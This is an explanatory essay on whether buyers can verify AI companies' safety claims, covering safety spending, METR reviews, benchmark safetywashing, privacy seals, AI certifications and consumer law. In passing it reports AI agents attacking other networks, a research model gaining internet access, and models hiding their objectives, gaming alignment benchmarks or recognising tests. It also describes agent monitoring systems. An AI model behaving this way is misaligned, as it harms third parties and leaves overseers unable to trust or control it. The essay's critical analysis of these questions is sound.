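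The 6% figure leaves out salaries, which may be the larger part of safety spending. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the figure doesn't measure the company's total safety effort. However, Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could reasonably be counted as safety or not, and it also makes the product easier to sell.

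Data from a single week can't show whether safety work grows when customers pay more. A company would have to publish the same figure regularly, with salaries included. Analysts could then see whether safety spending rose after an event that quickly brought in consumer revenue, such as the Pentagon dispute, and compare the change with that at developers whose revenue didn't jump. Even a clear rise might have another cause, such as a more dangerous model that needed more testing.

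Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its own AI agents. In August, a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so most urgent. These figures show that the safety work exists but not how well it works, because a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the system misses most bad behaviour.

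### Safety as an asset, a cost and a risk

A company has different reasons to talk about safety to customers and to shareholders. Customers may pay more for it, but shareholders may worry that it will reduce profits.

Anthropic's structure partly addresses that worry. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Managers who wanted to do unprofitable safety work would therefore be hard to remove, so Anthropic differs from the profit-maximizing company in the earlier model. But the duty to balance interests doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees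 together can overrule the trust.

Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 filing is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. The disclosures take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages and include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary, and plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

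If Mowshowitz is right, this matters for the premium, because a company's sacrifices are a weaker signal if it tells customers that it puts safety first and tells investors that this won't cost them much. Investors' analysts may not be looking for that signal anyway. PitchBook scored Anthropic on capital efficiency, revenue quality, computing independence, governance and the durability of its competitive advantage, but did not score safety separately.

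The company also presents its principles as a political risk. Its refusal in the Pentagon dispute won over many households but could still reduce its sales to businesses. The company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the "supply-chain risk" label in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing.

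Part of Anthropic's accounts supports the idea that a good reputation works as a bond. Much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and can leave quickly, while its own commitments last for years. A single equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years, and missing some payments could put other agreements in default. A scandal that drove away large customers would therefore be very expensive. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, including about 250 that each brought in at least $10 million, so together they accounted for more than $4 billion. Customers that large can demand evidence that a household can't.

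But they will mostly demand evidence about leaks, errors and outages, which affect their own business. The same commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep sales growing, and so to release new models quickly.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risk from its models, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of them. One review, published in May, covered Anthropic's February claim that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim.

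Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, which led it to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks.

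Customers could not have noticed that gap by using Claude, and Anthropic itself apparently took a long time to notice it. In the earlier model, this means the yearly chance of exposure, p, can be very low even when nobody is trying to hide a lapse. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap. But anyone who paid extra during those months for the industry's most careful safeguards got less than they thought, even though nobody had lied to them.

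Three METR researchers then examined the report's argument on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

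This is better evidence than any badge, but it isn't quite assurance. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the product's limited capability, not to the company's safety work. A buyer who read only that independent experts had confirmed the low risk would misunderstand what the premium had bought. The protection from limited capability also disappears as the product improves.

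In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR had much more access for this work, but the public saw less of the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate reason for a company worried about a race, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. But the same information is commercially valuable, so readers can't tell how much of the secrecy was needed for safety.

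Outside review can change how readers understand a company's public statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "roughly two, and possibly more" would have given readers a more accurate impression.

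Most of this scrutiny fell on Anthropic because it published long arguments and let outsiders criticize them. That doesn't mean it is less safe than companies METR has examined less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a broader pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. The panel relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a company can raise its grade by doing more safety work or by explaining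 its existing work better.

Anthropic and OpenAI had the same letter grade only two months before large numbers of people began downloading Claude and deleting ChatGPT in 2026. Those customers were reacting to news about military contracts, but the index suggests that the companies' overall safety practices differed much less than the headlines implied.

### When a safety score measures something else

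Developers often support safety claims with benchmark scores, which look more objective than a panel's grades. Ren and colleagues designed a three-step "safetywashing" test to find out whether buyers can learn anything about safety work from such scores.

First, they put each model's results on the standard capability tests onto a common scale. Next, they combined the results into one capability score, using the weighted average that best accounts for the differences between models:

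cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's result on the first test, and the weights w come from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. At 100% the rankings are identical, and at 0% knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Like the conversation test MT-Bench, a well-known test of truthfulness had a correlation with capability well above the 40% limit for a low correlation. For calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the result depended on the measure. One common measure also gives credit for correct answers, so it closely followed capability, while another that covers only the match between confidence and accuracy did not. On tests of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable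 models tended to look more dangerous.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful to customers. If larger models give fewer wrong answers about drug doses, people who ask about doses are safer. But the developer would have built the larger model anyway, so a premium based on that score pays for no additional safety work. A correlation across models also can't show what caused any one model's result, and a company might have earned its high score by working hard on truthfulness.

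The test misses a problem that may matter more now. A developer could train a model specifically to do well on a safety benchmark without making it behave better elsewhere. The score would then rise while capability stayed the same, so the correlation would fall and the benchmark would look more trustworthy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Models that recognize when they are being tested cause a similar problem, which Anthropic lists among the limits of its own risk assessment.

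Cotra's broader objection is that efforts to check companies' claims have moved faster than the ability to measure risk. Companies rarely make standardized, falsifiable claims about risk, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. If so, better auditors alone can't make these claims reliable. In the filing Nolan describes, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

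### Promises that became expensive

A promise to do costly safety work later is cheap when a company makes it. It becomes informative only when the bill arrives.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This was less generous than many readers assumed, because the amount was fixed and would not grow with the company's total. If that total had tripled each year, the promised amount would have been less than 1% of it after three years.

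In May 2024 both leaders of the superalignment team left, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Soon afterwards Fortune reported, citing sources familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it closed the team to integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had more to do. OpenAI never published an account of the promised computing power, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was provided or where it went.

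Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. A new version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while rivals went ahead. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

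Kaplan may be right that the world could become more dangerous if one careful developer stops and careless ones continue. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and could benefit from making it. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review, replacing a commitment to act with a commitment to inform people. Outsiders are more likely to discover a broken commitment under this policy, but it commits Anthropic to less.

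Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and its August risk report describes new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold can be stricter or clearer as well as looser. The problem for customers is that the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite it before the next report.

Other companies have also been late in keeping smaller promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. xAI published one in August.

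OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts in its favour. It stopped some training for two weeks in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access and can halt their output within 35 seconds. It also requires a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for its next use.

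OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training its best models must have been expensive in a close race, but it came after something had gone wrong, and the account is OpenAI's own. The pause also doesn't look like a response to consumers, since the company had kept growing after the February boycott. Cotra notes that Anthropic, which had gained from the boycott, also reported slowing some of its training. Both companies had just had serious incidents, which probably explain the slowdowns better than consumer pressure does.

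### Does a reputation for safety discipline a company?

In Klein and Leffler's theory, a company with a valuable reputation behaves well because it could lose that reputation. But a good reputation may also let a company do less, because people have stopped checking.

Amodei argued for something like the first view in an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, and Mowshowitz reprinted the reply. Amodei listed decisions from the past year that were good for safety and commercially costly, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delayed model, support for a California safety law, and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought that other considerations had compelled several of them. Calvin's list included the weaker scaling policy, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter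 to Congress that blamed cyberattacks by Claude mainly on a misconfiguration. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

Amodei also defended a "race to the top", in which a responsible company gets its rivals to follow its example, and said this works much better when that company is in the lead. On this view, commercial success contributes to safety because it gives the company influence. That may be true, but it makes the premium impossible to evaluate, because if a faster chip or a larger sales team counts as support for safety, so could any other use of a customer's extra $4.

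The change to Anthropic's scaling policy gives a rough test of whether customers punish a company for weakening a safety promise. Anthropic publicly weakened its best-known safety promise three days before the government's order against it, and Claude still gained paying customers for months. Customers didn't punish the change, at least while more dramatic news was competing for their attention. The test is imperfect because Anthropic announced the change openly and hadn't made a false claim, and many of the new customers had probably never heard of the policy.

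Experts, employees and officials did notice. They criticized the policy, reviewed the risk reports and drew a long public reply from the chief executive. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore seems to put some pressure on the company, but mainly through people who read the documents. For ordinary customers, the available evidence fits the second view better, since they kept supporting the company while its written commitment weakened.

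Former employees have seen work that outsiders can't. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton cites an attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and says Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. This is one person's testimony and doesn't measure either company's safety work, and satisfied employees seldom publish essays about why they stay. Leike's account of OpenAI has the same limits, but the two worked at rival companies two years apart and described the same pressure.

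Benton was about to join METR, which may soon get better access to developers. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. If they can publish that share regularly without the company's permission, outsiders could see whether safety work grows along with revenue.

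## Seals, certificates and the law: what makes a false safety claim costly

Few subscribers will read METR's reviews, but many would notice a seal on a chatbot's sign-up page. If the seal is good, they could learn in a second what took an evaluator weeks to find out, but a bad seal is only a label that costs little to get. Websites have displayed privacy seals since the late 1990s, long enough for researchers to learn which companies tend to buy them.

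### Website seals that pointed the wrong way

TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of these seals, charged websites up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. Edelman, who disclosed being on the advisory board of the company SiteAdvisor, compared its ratings of about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine. SiteAdvisor's robots entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. They also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and checked for spyware.

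| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for site popularity and when he compared only complex sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, the difference could be due to chance.

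Edelman used Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should reassure a sensible visitor. It should do so only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. In these data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

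TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, and that a third was on its list because of a database error. The first objection has some merit. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site sent, so a site could bombard its users and still qualify. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to things users cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. Most users probably didn't know how little those rules covered.

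### Why the wrong sellers buy a label

The sellers who most need a label have the most reason to buy it, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose an AI safety badge costs $2 million a year and the certifier hardly checks anything. A developer with a good reputation would gain only $1 million from the badge, because customers already trust it. A developer with a history of leaks would gain $5 million, so only that developer would buy the badge.

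Checking can reverse this. If the certifier kept the fee but rejected careless applicants more than 60% of the time, the developer with the leaks would, on average, lose money by applying. The badge would also become more informative, which could make it worth $2 million to the careful developer.

BBBOnLine seems to have come closer to this. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But careful evaluation was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants. Slowness might matter less for leading AI developers because there are few of them, although each releases new models every few months.

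TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% among 1,467 members two years later, and 3.4% among 1,554 in January 2006. These figures assume that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Reputable early members make a seal valuable, and if users learn slowly, careless companies that join later can profit from that reputation for years. An AI label that starts with the most careful developers could decline in the same way.

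A certifier has little reason to refuse applicants when it is paid only for the certificates it issues, as Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The certifier TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers about its checks on members. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member annually but, according to the complaint, failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The FTC (2015) approved a final order that banned such misstatements, required more record-keeping and made the company pay $200,000.

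The payment came to less than $200 for each missed check, or about a fortieth of the highest annual fee. About eight years passed between the first missed checks and the complaint. In the earlier honesty condition, then, both p, the yearly chance of exposure, and D, the cost of exposure, were low.

### Labels that sellers fill in themselves

Since December 2020 Apple has required app developers to declare what data they collect, and its App Store displays the answers as a privacy label. Google introduced a similar label in 2022. Neither company verifies every answer before publishing it.

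Konrad Kollnig and colleagues tested Apple's privacy labels in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) by examining the code and network traffic of iPhone apps. Among apps that declared they collected no data, about 80% contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code for following users. About 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as they opened. The traffic is stronger evidence of tracking, because an app can contain a library without using it.

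Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed 40 popular Android apps in *See No Evil* (2023). Nearly 80% had labels that conflicted with their own privacy policies. Mozilla didn't check what the apps actually did, so some of the labels may have been right and the policies wrong.

Many of these errors may be honest mistakes. When Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in Apple's form for a 2022 study, they found that the developers misunderstood its terms and didn't always know what data outside code in their apps collected. A self-declared AI safety label would probably contain similar mistakes, and they would be harder to correct. Anyone can record what an app sends from a phone, but outsiders can't see how an AI company tested a model before release.

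### What an AI developer can display in late 2026

Several marks are now available to companies that want to show that their AI is safe or well managed:

| Mark | Who checks | What they check | Who pays | Can the holder lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited certification body | How the company manages AI | The company | Yes |
| UL Mark under UL 3115 | UL Solutions | Documents about one version of a product, for one use | The product's maker | Yes, and a changed product may need a new certificate |
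| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, and an auditor it has accredited | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | The agent's vendor | Yes, for example by missing a quarterly test |
| Singapore's chatbot info card | No outsider | Nothing; the company offering the chatbot writes it | That company | No, because nobody awards it |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors check, for example, who is responsible for risks and how the company reviews them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw it. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had a certificate, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold them for some of their AI services, so certification does little to help customers choose among these companies. The standard also covers management and not the behaviour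 of each model, so a company could pass the audit while an important safeguard was failing, as Anthropic's classifiers did for eleven months.

UL Solutions is an American company whose mark has long appeared on electrical goods. It published UL 3115, its criteria for AI-based products, in October 2025. When announcing the service, the company said products could earn the mark through "testing and assessments". But in the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone said it was providing the service "entirely through document review". Slone also made clear that the mark applies to a specific version and use at one point in time, and does not declare AI safe in general.

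Shoppers who know the UL mark from toasters, which engineers physically test, may still read more into it than it certifies. UL Solutions describes it to clients as a "visible signal of independent safety assessment". UL Solutions reports that the first certificates went to Qcells, for software that manages data-centre energy, and to Omniconn, for a system that runs buildings. No leading chatbot is known to have one.

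AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what a model does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it for AI agents in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps it fix them, then attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or takes actions it shouldn't. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Sensiba, another auditing firm, says that auditors review working code and logs, and that an agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent is tested at least every three months.

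Schellman and Sensiba earn money from these audits. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives a more critical account. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to companies that hold it. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent the certificate covers. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would have to pay if a certified agent caused losses.

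That reply is reasonable for a customer-service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. It is weaker for harms that go unnoticed, can't be traced to the agent or aren't insured, which include most of the harms that the public kind of AI safety is meant to prevent. AIUC-1 has a section on harm to society, including cyberattacks and threats to national security, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy the requirements in areas that depend on judgement.

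Singapore's info card, from July 2026, is the only one of the four made mainly for ordinary chatbot users. IMDA, the government agency behind it, asks companies to say what a chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, how it handles data and how to report problems. "We take safety seriously" doesn't count as an adequate answer. But the scheme is voluntary, companies needn't publish test scores, and a company that builds on another developer's model isn't expected to vouch for that developer's safety tests. Users can still compare similar information about several chatbots, though they have the same reasons to doubt it as they have with app privacy labels.

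Outside auditors don't remove every doubt either. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for information-security certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied fabricating audit reports. According to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, an employee then gave an investigative newsletter many internal screenshots and videos. If the allegations are true, the companies displaying those certificates may have believed they had earned them, and the problem came to light only because an insider exposed it.

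### False claims under American consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and according to the law firm Hunton it was the basis of the TRUSTe case. The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it.

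The FTC applied this law to an AI safety product in November 2024. Evolv Technologies claimed that its scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects, and more than 800 American schools had them. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and raised alarms over laptops and water bottles. In one school, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but it had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

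Cancellation is a useful penalty because it takes away sales that the claim may have won. But the case depended on a failure that people could see. If a developer skipped a test for biological weapons, no comparable event would reveal it unless somebody used its model to make such a weapon.

Precise claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said that tests found it was 53% accurate on general text. If Workado had called the detector "responsible" instead, nobody could have tested the claim this way, and courts often treat such vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

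A private lawsuit over Claude subscriptions shows the same thing. Anthropic advertised plans with five or 20 times more usage than its basic paid plan, according to *Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users* (Constantin, 2026). Two customers calculated that for one model the weekly allowances were only 3.5 and six times larger. In November 2026 a judge let them pursue claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, partly because the explanation that the figures applied to each session was two links away from the main sales pages. The judge dismissed other claims, including one under California's false-advertising law, and hasn't decided whether Anthropic misled anyone. The case concerns usage, which these customers could measure, whereas customers who paid for careful safety testing could not measure what they had received.

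The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, only for breaking an order afterwards. Some observers think federal enforcement on AI is weakening. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) points out that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That reversal is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a developer that lied about its own safety work, because the FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool that other people could misuse.

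States have their own consumer laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. MLex's *Florida AG sues OpenAI, Sam Altman alleging harm to children* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. According to PPC Land, the complaint contrasts safety statements on OpenAI's website with harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused. The Florida Attorney General wants a court to stop the alleged practices and hold Altman personally liable.

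No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. If Florida won, its consumer law would allow a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A court that counted 100,000 misled subscribers as separate violations could in theory impose $1 billion, although judges often award much less than the maximum. Officials from 15 states have also asked OpenAI about the incident in which its agents attacked another company's network. The Iowa Attorney General, who leads the group, says OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws.

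### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, targets false claims about the public kind of AI safety. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A catastrophe under the law is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through weapons of mass destruction, certain acts by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

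Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they do. They can change the framework, but must explain any important change within 30 days. Breaking a published framework is now illegal, which gives customers an assurance they lacked with the voluntary promises described earlier.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only these larger developers face it. In the earlier invented example, a company saved $150 million a year by skipping safety work, so a $1 million penalty would take away less than 1% of the saving even if exposure were certain. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. The exemption protects honest mistakes, which matters because experts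 disagree about risk, but it makes violations harder to prove.

SB 53 may do more to raise the chance that a false claim is exposed. It protects employees who work on serious safety incidents when they report suspected violations to the authorities, and requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. But only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Reports of serious safety incidents are also exempt from the state's public records law, so from 2027 the public will get only an annual summary that doesn't name companies.

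The law's first public test came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says this model didn't need them, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model*. The dispute is partly about what OpenAI's framework means, and a company that words its framework loosely will find it easier to argue that it complied. No penalty under SB 53 is known so far.

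The federal government may try to overturn the law. An executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but it doesn't cancel any of them by itself, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring lawsuits, but it had filed none when the firm wrote ahead of deadlines in March. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicts that one argument against laws such as SB 53 will be that they violate the constitutional right to free speech. That argument would be stronger against a duty to publish a framework than against the ban on false statements, because American law gives misleading commercial speech little protection.

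In a related case, xAI challenged another California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block that law and that California has asked an appeals court to agree. In Congress, a draft bipartisan bill by two House members would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks but would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. For now, lawyers writing in Best Lawyers advise developers to obey the state laws in force.

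### Could European rules on green labels reach "responsible AI"?

Directive 2024/825 has applied in the European Union since 27 September 2026. It mainly targets greenwashing, but its ban on unsupported labels goes beyond environmental claims. A sustainability label is any voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. A company may not display one unless a public authority created it or it belongs to a proper certification scheme.

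A "responsible AI" badge might qualify as social under the directive. Its introduction gives examples of social characteristics, including working conditions, respect for human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments such as animal welfare. A badge that promised fair treatment or respect for human rights would fit that list well, but one that promised only strong defences against hackers looks more like an ordinary claim about product quality. The directive doesn't mention AI safety, and no court is known to have decided the question.

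The directive bans vague environmental claims such as "green" unless the company can show excellent environmental performance, but it has no equivalent ban on vague social claims. A developer that replaces its badge with the words "we build AI responsibly" would avoid the label rule. It would still have to obey the general ban on misleading consumers, which now expressly covers a product's social characteristics.

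If the rule covers AI badges, some existing schemes might have to change. A valid scheme must be open to every company that meets its requirements, consult experts, have a way to suspend or withdraw the label, and have compliance checked by someone independent of both the company and the scheme's owner. AIUC owns AIUC-1 and runs its technical tests, and UL Solutions applies criteria it wrote, so both may fail the independence requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 is more likely to meet it, because ISO writes the standard and separate accredited bodies do the audits.

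EU law also allows larger penalties than SB 53. When several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. For a developer with an annual turnover of €2 billion there, the maximum would be at least €80 million.

### What labels can do for buyers

A subscriber who wants to compare four chatbots can't read four safety frameworks and several hundred pages of risk reports. A label lets them compare the chatbots in a few seconds, and it can make money for the company that holds it. Edelman cites a study by Michael Baye and John Morgan in which online shops with a seal charged more without losing customers. If an AI label were hard to get without real safety work, the same effect would make customers pay for that work.

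But a pass-or-fail label, as in the earlier model, rewards companies only for meeting the minimum standard. It can also mislead people even when it is accurate. Edelman thought users took privacy seals as a general sign of good business practice, and chatbot customers could easily take a certificate of good management as proof that the chatbot is safe.

Labels may also delay stronger rules. The companies that founded TRUSTe wanted an alternative to privacy regulation, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals instead of a comprehensive law. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had helped found TRUSTe, told the FTC it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. AI developers could gain a similar delay by offering a voluntary badge in place of a legal duty.

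### Designing a label that is expensive to fake

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). A central fund paid these plants' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

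Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Still, it shows that auditors who depend on a company for their next job may be hiding a great deal.

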